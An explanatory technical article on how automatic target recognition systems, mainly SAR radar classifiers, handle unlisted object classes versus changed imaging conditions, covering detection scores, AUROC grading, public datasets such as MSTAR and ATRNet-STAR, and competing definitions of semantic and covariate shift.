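# New object classes versus changed conditions in automatic target recognition

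## How a target recogniser handles an input it was not trained for

Automatic target recognition software assigns an object in a sensor image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "T-72 tank" or "M35 truck". The image may come from a radar, an infrared sensor or an ordinary camera. Armed forces use the software to get through more imagery than their analysts could examine unaided, and the same techniques support ship monitoring and fishery supervision. A recogniser's class library consists of the classes it can assign and the images its developers trained it on.

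No library of target classes and training images covers every input. An object may belong to a class that is not in the library (a new class, which researchers call semantic novelty). It may also belong to a listed class but be imaged under weather, terrain, viewing angles or sensor settings that differ from those in the training images (a changed condition, or covariate shift). In either case, a recogniser without further safeguards will still assign the object to one of its listed classes.

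### From sensor image to named class

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard design to Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, in 1993. The design has three stages. Prescreening searches a large scene and discards background that clearly holds no target. Discrimination separates the remaining candidates into real targets and natural clutter. Classification then names each target.

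*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a complete system of this type, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing for image analysts. A detector looked for spots of high radar contrast and cut out a small image, called a chip, around each one. Other software then measured features such as length and width and discarded chips that did not look like targets. The classifier compared each remaining chip with stored templates. The published tests used 72 templates per vehicle, each an average image of that vehicle from one direction. The system converted the best match for each vehicle type into a confidence value, and an analyst reviewed the result next to the chip and the matching templates.

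Most current recognisers use a neural network instead of the templates. The network computes one raw score per library class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by their total. With three classes and raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The recogniser reports the class with the largest share.

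This calculation cannot return "none of these". The shares add up to 1 whatever the chip shows, so a library class always ranks first. A large top share doesn't prove a good match either, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. A chip that fits all three classes badly, with raw scores of 1, −1 and −2, gets the same shares as before, including 84% for the leading class.

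### An unlisted vehicle and an unusual angle

Suppose a recogniser is trained on radar images of ten vehicles, all on grass and all taken with the radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle). If it is then given an image of a truck that is not one of the ten, on the same grass and at the same angle, every name it can give is wrong, and the only correct response is to withhold the answer. If it is given an image of one of the ten vehicles, a tank, at a depression angle of 45°, the image looks unlike anything in the training set, but the recogniser may well still name the tank correctly. Withholding the answer could throw away a correct identification, so the sensible response depends on how accurate the recogniser remains at the new angle.

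Novak and colleagues tested one classifier on both a new object class and a changed condition. The classifier had ten classes and could also declare an image "unknown". The new class was the HMMWV, a light utility vehicle. The classifier declared 187 of 244 HMMWV images unknown and assigned the other 57 to one of its ten classes, most often the M113, an armoured personnel carrier. The changed condition was a T-72 tank carrying fuel drums that the training tank lacked. The classifier named it correctly in 216 of 255 images and declared the other 39 unknown.

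With a neural network the mismatch can be much larger. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, took networks trained on simulated radar images at depression angles near 15° and tested them on two listed vehicles at about 30°. Their detector flagged between 82% and 96% of the images as outliers, depending on the network. The share of vehicles named correctly ranged from 26% to 81%, and the network with the most outliers was also the most accurate. The set held only 114 images, but it is enough to show that an image can be unfamiliar to a network without causing a wrong answer. More ordinary changes raise the same issue. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

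### Scores, thresholds and rejection

Out-of-distribution detection means scoring each input by how closely it resembles the training data. This number is called the detection score, and a higher score here always means a more familiar input. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, gives the usual rule that the system releases the recogniser's answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains, which is called rejection. One simple detection score is the largest softmax share.

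Ten invented images show how researchers grade such a detector. Five are familiar and five are not, and the unfamiliar ones include both kinds.

| Image | What it shows | Recogniser's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed vehicle, usual conditions | Right | 0.98 |
| 2 | Listed vehicle, usual conditions | Right | 0.95 |
| 3 | Unlisted vehicle | Wrong | 0.92 |
| 4 | Listed vehicle, usual conditions | Right | 0.90 |
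| 5 | Listed vehicle, usual conditions | Right | 0.80 |
| 6 | Listed vehicle, steeper angle | Right | 0.70 |
| 7 | Listed vehicle, usual conditions | Right | 0.60 |
| 8 | Listed vehicle, steeper angle | Right | 0.55 |
| 9 | Unlisted vehicle | Wrong | 0.40 |
| 10 | Unlisted vehicle | Wrong | 0.30 |

The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores above a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Five familiar and five unfamiliar images make 25 pairs. Two familiar images score above image 3, four score above image 6, and all five score above each of images 8, 9 and 10. So 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 84%. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing averages 50%.

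AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a system in use has only one. Developers often have only familiar images to set it with, so they commonly choose the threshold that accepts 95% of those. The share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at that threshold is the false acceptance at 95%, which papers abbreviate as FPR95. With only five familiar images, accepting four would be 80%, so the threshold has to accept all five, which puts it at 0.60. Two of the five unfamiliar images, 3 and 6, also pass, so the false acceptance is 40%, even though the detector's AUROC looked respectable.

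Of the two "false" acceptances, image 3 is worse because it shows an unlisted vehicle that the recogniser misnamed, while image 6 shows a listed vehicle that it named correctly. This grading also counts the rejection of image 8 as a success, even though that rejection discards a correct answer. A tester who reads only the 40% figure would miss these differences. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would block every unlisted vehicle but let through only two of the seven correct answers.

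The operator's risk depends on how common unfamiliar objects are, but neither grade does. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images and its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of the images are unfamiliar, the system releases 855 answers about familiar images and 40 about unfamiliar ones. If 500 are unfamiliar, it releases 475 and 200, so about three in ten released answers concern unfamiliar images.

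An AUROC can also fall below 50%, which means the detector tends to score unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. Inkawhich trained a seven-class vehicle classifier on 25 radar images per class, then tested it with pictures of handwritten digits. With ordinary training and a score based on the largest softmax share, the AUROC was 22%, so the digit scored higher than the real vehicle in more than three quarters of digit-vehicle pairs. The network had very little training data, and a different training method largely fixed the problem, but the result shows that a high softmax share can be poor evidence that an input is familiar.

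Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better images can reduce both. When Novak and colleagues sharpened their radar images with extra processing, the number of HMMWV images wrongly labelled as a vehicle in the library fell from 57 to 21, and the number of rejected images of the T-72 with fuel drums fell from 39 to 23.

### What a radar image contains

Most of the public evidence on target recognition comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). The radar sends out pulses and records their echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Fine detail normally requires a long antenna. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives the example of a satellite radar with a 5 cm wavelength, which would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m on the ground. SAR avoids this by moving a short antenna and combining its successive echoes as though they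 came from a long one.

The resulting image looks only loosely like a photograph. Metal corners and flat plates appear as bright spots. A grainy pattern called speckle covers the scene because each patch of ground contains many small reflectors whose echoes the radar cannot separate. A tall object casts a dark shadow behind it, where the beam cannot reach, as the Alaska Satellite Facility explains. The top of the object may also appear shifted towards the radar because its echo arrives before the echo from the base, an effect called layover.

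The shadow and bright spots in a target's radar image depend on the viewing angle. On flat ground, the length of a shadow is the object's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle. A vehicle 2 m tall casts a shadow of 7.5 m at 15° and 6.5 m at 17°, but only 3.5 m at 30° and 2 m at 45°. Zhou and colleagues note that even fairly small changes in viewing angle can also alter a target's main reflections, which appear as the bright spots. A steeper view of a known tank is therefore a bigger change for a radar recogniser than someone used to photographs might expect.

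### The public radar sets

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dates from the 1990s and is still the most used dataset. Its standard test covers ten vehicles, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks, several armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), developers train on 3,671 images at a depression angle of 17° and test on 3,203 images at 15°, with views from nearly every compass direction. This setup is called the standard operating condition. Tests with larger changes are called extended operating conditions. In a common one, developers train at 17° and test at 30°.

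Recognisers now score close to 99% under MSTAR's standard condition. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, attribute part of this to how easy the dataset is: the vehicles sit in the centre of the chip, and most of the public images come from one grassy location. A network can often identify the class from the ground alone. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR chip, including the vehicle, and a network trained on what remained still classified 73% of the test images correctly.

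MSTAR has no built-in test for new classes, so researchers make one by leaving some vehicle classes out of training. Inkawhich trained on seven of the ten classes, chosen at random each time, and treated the other three as new. Because the radar and collection conditions stay the same, this kind of test isolates the change of vehicle fairly well.

SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) pairs 1,345 measured images with simulated ones. It also has ten classes, five of them shared with MSTAR's standard ten, and its views span only 70° of the compass. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how computer models of the vehicles were adjusted to match photographs from the original collection, down to the position of small hatches. The simulated images still differ from the measured ones in some ways, since their ground is flat and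 empty and their vehicles have no dents or dirt. Training a recogniser on the simulated half and testing it on the measured half therefore changes the conditions while keeping the classes the same. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, by Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, adds the rest of the public MSTAR images, partly to test recognisers against vehicles outside the library.

ATRNet-STAR is the largest and newest of these datasets. Liu and colleagues flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. They used four depression angles from 15° to 60° and two radar bands, and placed the vehicles off-centre in the image chips. The published total of 194,324 images includes each chip twice, once in each of two coordinate systems; Shaya counts 97,375 distinct chips. The dataset allows far better tests of changed conditions than MSTAR,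 but it contains no military vehicles.

### What the operator sees

Analysts using the 1997 system could compare a chip with the templates used to name it and send the radar back for a sharper image. A neural network usually gives only a name and a confidence score. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) notes that people have difficulty verifying such an output. "T-72, 93%" could mean a T-72 in ordinary conditions, a T-72 correctly named from an odd angle, or a vehicle that is not in the library. An operator who knew which it was could take another image from a more familiar angle in the second case, or seek another source of identification in the third.

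In his work on incomplete libraries, Shaya trained a network on 30 of the ATRNet-STAR vehicles at depression angles of 15° and 60°, and on the other ten at 15° only. At 60°, it named the 30 correctly 69% of the time, which would give an operator some reason to trust it. It named the other ten correctly in only 9% of images and gave them the name of one of the 30 in 89.5%. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the published figures do not include the network's confidence. The depression angle is recorded for every image, so software could warn that it is far from the training data, but there is no such record to flag a vehicle that is missing from the library altogether.

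## Sorting inputs into new classes and changed conditions

Before testers can measure how a recogniser handles unfamiliar inputs, they must decide which test images show a new class and which show a listed class in changed conditions. Most images are easy to sort, but a convincing decoy or a listed tank with added armour is harder, and researchers disagree on the definitions that would settle such cases. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a study of classifiers for very similar birds, cars and aircraft, calls distinguishing new classes from changed conditions the "fundamental challenge" in recognising unlisted classes.

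The sorting also affects a detector's AUROC. The ten invented images in the previous section gave an AUROC of 84% when the two listed vehicles at a steeper angle counted as unfamiliar. If those two count as familiar instead, the seven familiar and three unfamiliar images make 21 pairs. The detector orders 16 of them correctly, so its AUROC falls to 76% even though its scores haven't changed. Researchers have used both conventions. *COOkeD* (2025) counts images taken under changed conditions as familiar, because a classifier should still be able to name the object. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, mention an earlier method, Generalized ODIN, whose developers counted all such images as unfamiliar.

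### The formal definitions

The definitions rest on two quantities. P(x) is the probability of receiving a particular image x, and P(y|x) is the probability that the object in image x belongs to class y. Yang and colleagues compare these between training and testing:

- **Covariate shift:** P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x).
- **Semantic shift:** Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅, where Y_train and Y_test are the sets of classes in the training and test data. The two sets share no class, so every test class had probability zero in training.

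In the earlier example, a recogniser trained at 17° is given a listed tank at 45°. P(x) has changed, because images taken at such a steep angle had practically no chance of appearing in training. The image still shows the same tank, so P(y|x) has not changed. The unlisted truck is a semantic shift, because its class is not in Y_train.

The covariate definition requires P(y|x) to stay the same, but training data provide no information about P(y|x) for an image that could never have appeared among them. Applying the definition to an image taken at 45° therefore assumes that the people who labelled the training images would have given it the label it has now. That assumption is usually reasonable for a clear picture of a tank, but less so for a blurred one.

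### Published definitions that disagree

Some papers define semantic shift as a change in P(y), the share of images in each class. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives this formula, although its text makes clear that semantic shift means unseen classes. Read literally, the formula would also cover a battlefield where listed trucks outnumber listed tanks, even though the library still has a right answer for every vehicle there. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) avoids this problem by calling a change in class proportions "label shift" and keeping "semantic shift" for classes absent from training. However, Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class.

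Papers also disagree about whether semantic shift changes P(x). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, first define semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays fixed. A truck outside the listed classes does not fit this definition, because its images are also new. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey that many later papers follow, notes that a shift in P(y) naturally brings a shift in P(x). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, count any change in P(y|x) as semantic, whether or not P(x) changes. Their example is a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats.

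Wang and colleagues later offer a definition that is easier to apply. They divide an image's attributes into semantic ones, which determine its class, and covariate ones, which can vary without changing the class. For a tank, hull shape and main gun would be semantic, while terrain, weather and depression angle would be covariate. They add that no single way of framing the problem is best.

Researchers can also put the same input in different groups. Hodge and colleagues list a change in camera angle as a possible cause of semantic shift, while radar researchers normally treat viewing angle as an operating condition. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for instance, groups depression angle with target version and image noise.

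### Image frequencies and the turned tank

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, define semantic shift and covariate shift by image frequencies, without mentioning classes. They blur each image slightly with a filter, which keeps the low frequencies, meaning broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness. Subtracting the blurred version from the original leaves the high frequencies, such as edges, texture and grain. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the low frequencies while the high frequencies keep their usual relationship to them. Covariate shift is a change in that relationship while the distribution of the low frequencies stays the same.

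The definition suits its original purpose of finding sensor faults. Random noise changes the grain of a picture but leaves its broad shapes mostly intact. A change of aspect angle (the side of the target that faces the radar) shows why the definition fails for sorting target images.

According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, the views in the SAMPLE dataset cover only azimuths from 10° to 80°. A recogniser trained on those views might be given a tank that is in its library but turned 90° from one of them. If the tank is 7 m long and 3.5 m wide, and each pixel covers one foot, the hull fills about 23 by 12 pixels. Viviers and colleagues got their best results with a filter whose standard deviation is one pixel, which blurs small details but preserves an outline of that size. The turn swaps the long and short sides of the outline and changes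 the shape of the shadow. These changes alter the low frequencies, so under the definition they count as semantic shift, even though the tank is in the library.

The definition can also misclassify a new class as a changed condition. An unlisted tank with nearly the same hull as a listed one but different small fittings would differ from it mainly in high frequencies. The definition would then give covariate shift, even though no class in the library is correct for the tank. The paper acknowledges that covariate shifts can affect all frequency bands and mentions contrast adjustments, which alter low frequencies. The attribute definition from Wang and colleagues sorts both tanks correctly, provided someone has decided which attributes determine the class.

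### How the class list moves the line

Whether an input counts as a new class or a changed condition depends on the labels. Yang and colleagues imagine showing a cat to a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle. The cat is technically a new class because it is neither. But the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an unfamiliar kind of animal. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

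Whether a target belongs to a new class depends on the labels the recogniser can assign. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) sorts the ten MSTAR vehicles by type, with the T-62 and T-72 as tanks and the ZIL-131 as a truck. The M60 tank is not among the ten. If a recogniser must name the vehicle model, the M60 is a new class because none of the available labels is correct. If it only has to answer "tank or truck", the same image shows a variation within a listed class. Rejecting the image would prevent an error in the first system but could discard a correct answer in the second.

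A finer list of classes, by contrast, turns some changed conditions into new classes. MSTAR contains several variants of both the T-72 and the BMP-2 (an infantry fighting vehicle), with small differences in equipment such as side skirts, and researchers usually give all the variants of a vehicle one label. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) trains on one T-72, serial number 132, and uses five others to test a change of configuration. An analyst who needed to know the exact variant would have to treat those five as new classes. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) also keeps T-72 variants within the T-72 class, and treats MSTAR's "confuser" images as a separate group. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, found that researchers had built so many different MSTAR tests,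 some across classes and some across variants of one class, that they could not compare their methods directly.

Class names are often too vague to show whether an input belongs to a new class. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) points out that the same animal can be labelled an elephant, a mammal, a vertebrate or simply an animal. It criticises a common test in which a network learns aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks and must then flag bees and porcupines, because it is unclear which distinction the network was supposed to learn. It recommends test sets whose classes all differ in one defined respect, such as species of bird. A list of vehicle models meets that standard better than one that mixes "T-72" with "truck".

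Overlapping names can also let listed classes into a test of new ones. When Yang and colleagues collected photographs of new classes, they excluded every category broader or narrower than a listed one, because pictures labelled "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream, which was on the list. Similarly, a folder of supposedly unlisted targets labelled "armoured vehicle" could contain listed T-72s. The simplest way to prevent this is to write down which models, variants and states each class covers before collecting any test images.

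### When the image no longer holds the answer

Changed conditions can break the assumption that P(y|x) stays fixed. Suppose a library has two vehicles that look the same except that model A has a long gun barrel and model B has none. The training set has 100 images of each, and the barrel is visible in every image of A, so an image with no visible barrel has a 100% probability of showing B. In use, there are again 100 images of each, but camouflage netting hides the barrel in 40 of the images of A. Of the 140 images with no visible barrel, 100 show B and 40 show A, so the probability of B falls to 71%. The recogniser will probably label all 140 as B, and the 40 images of A may not look unusual.

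Both vehicles are still in the library and neither has changed its identity, but the evidence that separated them is gone. Blur can also remove such evidence by merging two bright spots into one, and so can the loss of a shadow. Shaya cites an experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which a network recognised MSTAR vehicles with 77.0% accuracy from the shadow region alone, so shadows can carry a good deal of information about the class. Shadows shrink as the depression angle steepens, and nearby trees may hide what is left. This partly supports the view of Hodge and colleagues that a new camera angle can create a semantic gap, but only where the new angle hides detail needed to tell the classes apart.

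Some classes look the same in an image even in good conditions. Yang and colleagues note that people can hardly tell a violin from a viola in a photograph unless the two lie side by side. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing 637 new classes that a person could reliably distinguish from the listed ones. A command vehicle that differs from the standard model only in its internal radios would present the same problem.

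### Three questions for hard cases

Three questions sort most of the difficult inputs:

1. Is the right answer in the library?
2. Can an expert still read that answer from this image?
3. Did the testers measure accuracy in this condition?

The expert in question 2 is an experienced image analyst who has the same image as the recogniser and no other intelligence. Question 2 is whether this analyst could tell that the object is something else when the right answer is not in the library.

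Question 3 is separate because a system's specification may cover conditions that its data do not. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the conditions a system is meant to work in (its operational design domain) from the part of that domain its model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may not have been learned if only a few training images showed it. A target recogniser specified for all seasons but tested only on dry ground has the same kind of gap between its specification and its data.

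The table applies the questions to a hypothetical recogniser whose library includes the T-72. Its T-72 class covers every working T-72 but not wrecks, and its testing included side skirts but no other change in the table.

| Input | In the library? | Readable? | Tested? | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 variant with side skirts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changed condition, accuracy known |
| T-72 with added armour | Yes | Yes | No | Changed condition, accuracy unknown |
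| T-72 under netting that hides the turret | Yes | No | No | Changed condition, evidence lost |
| Burnt-out T-72 without a turret | No | Yes | No | New class |
| Accurate decoy of a T-72 | No | No | No | New class, invisible in the image |
| Unlisted truck at an untested angle | No | Yes | No | New class in a changed condition |

**Variants and added armour.** Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, put modified objects in their own category, between unseen classes and changes in lighting or weather. Their example is a known type of vehicle with an unusual trailer or a large bullbar. For target recognition, it is enough to ask whether the modification changes the correct label. Extra armour on a T-72 does not change it, and neither do the fuel drums on the T-72 that Novak and colleagues tested. Converting the tank into a bridge-layer probably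 does, if users of the system need to tell the two apart.

**Camouflage.** Netting doesn't change whether the vehicle's class is in the library, so the sorting depends on what the net hides. An analyst may still be sure of the vehicle's class when a net covers the rear deck, but may recognize only "some kind of tracked vehicle" when it covers the turret and gun. Testers should sort these images individually, because a single "camouflaged" label would mix identifiable vehicles with ambiguous ones.

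Whether a wrecked tank counts as a new class or a changed condition depends on what the class is for. If "T-72" means any T-72, a wreck is a known object in poor condition. If it means only a working tank, the wreck belongs to a class the library lacks, and calling it a T-72 is an error that could send a weapon to a target that is already destroyed. MSTAR includes images of vehicles with movable parts in different positions, but these don't settle the question because a turned turret is a much smaller change than a missing one.

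**Decoys.** An inflatable tank is not a tank, so no class in the library is correct for it. A crude decoy may be detectable because fabric and metal reflect radar differently, but a perfect one would produce the same images as the real vehicle. If an enemy fields 100 tanks and 50 perfect decoys, an image that used to mean "tank" with certainty now means it with a probability of two in three. P(y|x) has changed while the images have not, which fits the first definition of semantic shift given by Wang and colleagues. An ordinary unlisted truck did not fit that definition. No detection score can distinguish a perfect decoy from a tank, because the score is computed only from the image, but another sensor might.

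**A new class in a changed condition.** The library has no correct label for an unlisted truck at 45° or any other angle. The combination mainly complicates testing, because a detector may flag the image because of its angle and be credited with recognizing the truck as new. *COOkeD* describes this problem in tests on photographs, where test sets close to the training classes differ only in what they show, while distant sets usually also differ in appearance, which makes them easier to detect. A tester who records the class and condition of every image separately can at least compare the truck at 45° with listed vehicles at 45°.

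### Grading both shifts by degree

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, doubt that a yes-or-no line is possible. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand someone can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap. Some benchmarks, for example, treat "African bush elephant" as a new class for a classifier that already knows "African elephant". Long, Zhang and colleagues instead measure how far each image lies from the training data in content and in appearance.

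Their measure uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, which turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers. They used text to train a transformation that splits this list into two halves. Training pushed the first halves apart when two sentences differed only in subject, and the second halves apart when they differed only in style. They then applied the transformation to pictures. A test picture's semantic shift is the distance between the first half of its list and the first halves for its nearest training pictures. Its covariate shift is calculated the same way from the second halves.

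The split worked fairly well. CLIP classified 67.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly using the first half alone, compared with 70.1% using the full list. Using the second half alone, it classified 7.3% correctly, which is low but well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

Long and colleagues sorted about 11.6 million photographs into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, making 64 groups, and tested eight detection methods on them. For most methods, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. When the score was the largest softmax probability, each step up in semantic shift raised the AUROC by about 5.6 points on average. Each step up in covariate shift lowered it by about 2.0, so an unfamiliar appearance made new classes slightly harder to detect in these photographs.

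More extreme changes in appearance had the opposite effect on several methods. The researchers generated a second set of pictures in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass. On these, the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training data, rose 2.9 points for each step of covariate shift and 2.7 for each step of semantic shift, so it responded about as strongly to style as to content. Yang and colleagues, using different photographs, also found that several newer scores react strongly to changes in appearance.

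Two features of the benchmark make these figures harder to interpret. It counts every test picture as unfamiliar, but some at the lowest semantic level show a listed class under another name, so a low AUROC there may be correct. The two shifts also tend to occur together in real photographs. The group with the largest covariate shift and the smallest semantic shift contained no pictures, and several others contained too few for a fair test. The generated set fills those gaps with 5,000 pictures per group, but detectors can partly recognise that these pictures are generated.

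In target recognition, a graded scale can show how difficult a test image is, but it cannot replace a check of whether the target's class is in the library. An unlisted tank that closely resembles the T-72 would have a very small semantic shift, and "T-72" would still be the wrong name for it. Depression angle gives a natural scale for one changed condition, but radar lacks a good way to measure semantic shift. In early tests, Shaya found that features from CLIP, and from a version of it built for radar, did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task.

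## Measuring how changed conditions degrade recognition

The last of the three sorting questions was whether testers have measured accuracy in a given condition. To measure it, they train a recogniser under one set of conditions and test it on the same classes with one condition altered. Because the library contains the correct class for every test image, new object classes cannot cause a fall in accuracy. Testers alter one condition at a time so they can tell which change caused the fall. If a recogniser trained on summer grass at 17° lost half its accuracy in snow at 45°, they would not know whether to collect more winter images or more images at steep angles.

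The testers also need a baseline from unchanged conditions, ideally with a training set of the same size, since a smaller set lowers accuracy by itself. The number of classes matters too, because random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten classes but 2.5% with forty.

### Scene, angle, band and polarisation

ATRNet-STAR, the set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types, comes with official tests of this kind, and Liu and colleagues ran ten recognition methods on each. Two of the tests change a sensor setting, either the radar band or the polarisation. The radar band is the range of frequencies the radar transmits, here X-band (9.6 GHz) or Ku-band (14.6 GHz). Polarisation is the orientation of the radar wave, which can be horizontal or vertical. The radar can send and receive in either orientation, so there are four combinations. The table gives results for ConvNeXt, a widely used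 image network first trained on photographs, and for the best of the ten methods on each test.

| Changed condition | Trained on | Tested on | Training images | ConvNeXt | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random 70% of images | Other 30% | 68,091 | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Band | X-band | Ku-band | 27,711 | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | Horizontal only | Other three | 24,361 | 83.1% | 84.6% |
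| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 24,361 | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Azimuth | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 18,636 | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 16.5% | 33.6% |

ConvNeXt lost between 8 and 13 points when tested on a new band or polarisation, and between 53 and 80 when tested on a new scene or viewing angle. Smaller training sets explain little of this difference, because the band and polarisation tests also used well under half as many training images as the baseline. Liu and colleagues consider changes of band and polarisation largely solved for the best networks, but they found no good method for changes of scene or angle.

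The polarisation test is probably easier than it looks. It has almost exactly three test images for every training image, which suggests that most test images show the same vehicle in the same spot and from the same direction as a training image, but in a different polarisation. The ground around the vehicle would then be nearly the same too.

Scene, azimuth and depression angle are harder to rank by how much they degrade recognition. ConvNeXt scored lowest on new scenes, but the best score on new scenes (33.6%) was higher than the best on new azimuths (29.0%). The ranking also depends on how large a change the testers chose, and there is no common unit for comparing 45° of depression with a move from sand to city. ConvNeXt's 43.1% on depression angle is an average of 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°, where the loss is about as large as for azimuth.

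The azimuth results don't fall steadily with distance from the training views either. ConvNeXt scored 36.6% and 26.2% on the two ranges next to the training range, 13.5% and 10.6% on the two beyond those, and 19.9% on the range directly opposite, from 180° to 240°. A likely reason is that a vehicle seen from the opposite direction has roughly the same outline, whereas a quarter turn swaps its long and short sides.

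The scene test changes slightly more than the scene. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear on bare soil, so the networks learned the other 29 from sandstone alone. The radar viewed the training vehicles at azimuth steps of 30° but the city vehicles at steps of 5°, so many city views fall between the training ones. That doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the factory images have the same 30° steps as the training images and ConvNeXt scored lower on them (14.4%) than on the city images (17.9%). It scored lowest in woodland, at 4.2%. Nearby trees add reflections to the vehicle's image, and their layover can fall across it. HDANet, a network that also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, scored 27.6% there and had the best overall score on new scenes.

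*SAR-GTR* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a very different design but has the same weak points. It describes each target by its strongest reflection points and the distances between them, and combines this with an ordinary image network. The method scored 85.2% on the band test and 73.3% on polarisation, but 37.8% on depression angle and 27.1% on azimuth. Its 31.8% for new scenes is a plain average of the three scenes. Weighting by the number of images in each scene, as in the official results, gives about 33.4%, almost the same as HDANet's score.

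None of these tests covers bad weather. Liu and colleagues collected most of the images at night, in light wind and without rain or snow.

### How much the ground contributes

A recogniser may lose accuracy in a new scene because the vehicle looks different there, or because the recogniser had relied on the ground in the old scene. Shaya separated these causes by training three versions of ConvNeXt on different parts of each image chip. He trained one on the whole chip, one on only the ground, with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and one on only the contents of that square. The square was the same size for every chip in a given test, so its size gave no clue to the vehicle's size. Each figure below is the average of three training runs.

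| Test | Whole chip | Ground only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard condition | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the 73.3% accuracy comes from a frame of ground 16 pixels wide at the edge of the chip. Blanking out a smaller square, which left a frame twice as wide, raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the clues to the class are not concentrated next to the vehicle. Shaya credits the discovery of this problem to Schumacher and colleagues, who pointed out in 2004 and 2005 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground. ATRNet-STAR may have the same problem, although researchers had hoped its five scenes would prevent it. Its standard test divides the images at random,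 so pictures of one vehicle from nearly the same direction can end up in both the training and test sets, with nearly the same ground in each.

A high score from the ground alone shows that the ground contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not how much a network trained on whole chips uses that information. In another experiment that Shaya cites, Belloni and colleagues tested this more directly by taking a network trained on whole MSTAR chips and removing the ground from the test images only. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when they hid the vehicle (27%). Part of that fall may have occurred because the network wasn't trained on blanked images, a problem Shaya reduced by blanking the same areas in training and testing.

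The change of scene gives better evidence that networks rely on the ground. On new scenes, the network given whole chips classified 22.8% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 30.8% for the network given only the vehicle. The extra pixels made the first network less accurate, which makes sense if it had learned to associate certain ground with certain vehicles. The ground-only network's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, so almost nothing it had learned about the ground was useful on new scenes.

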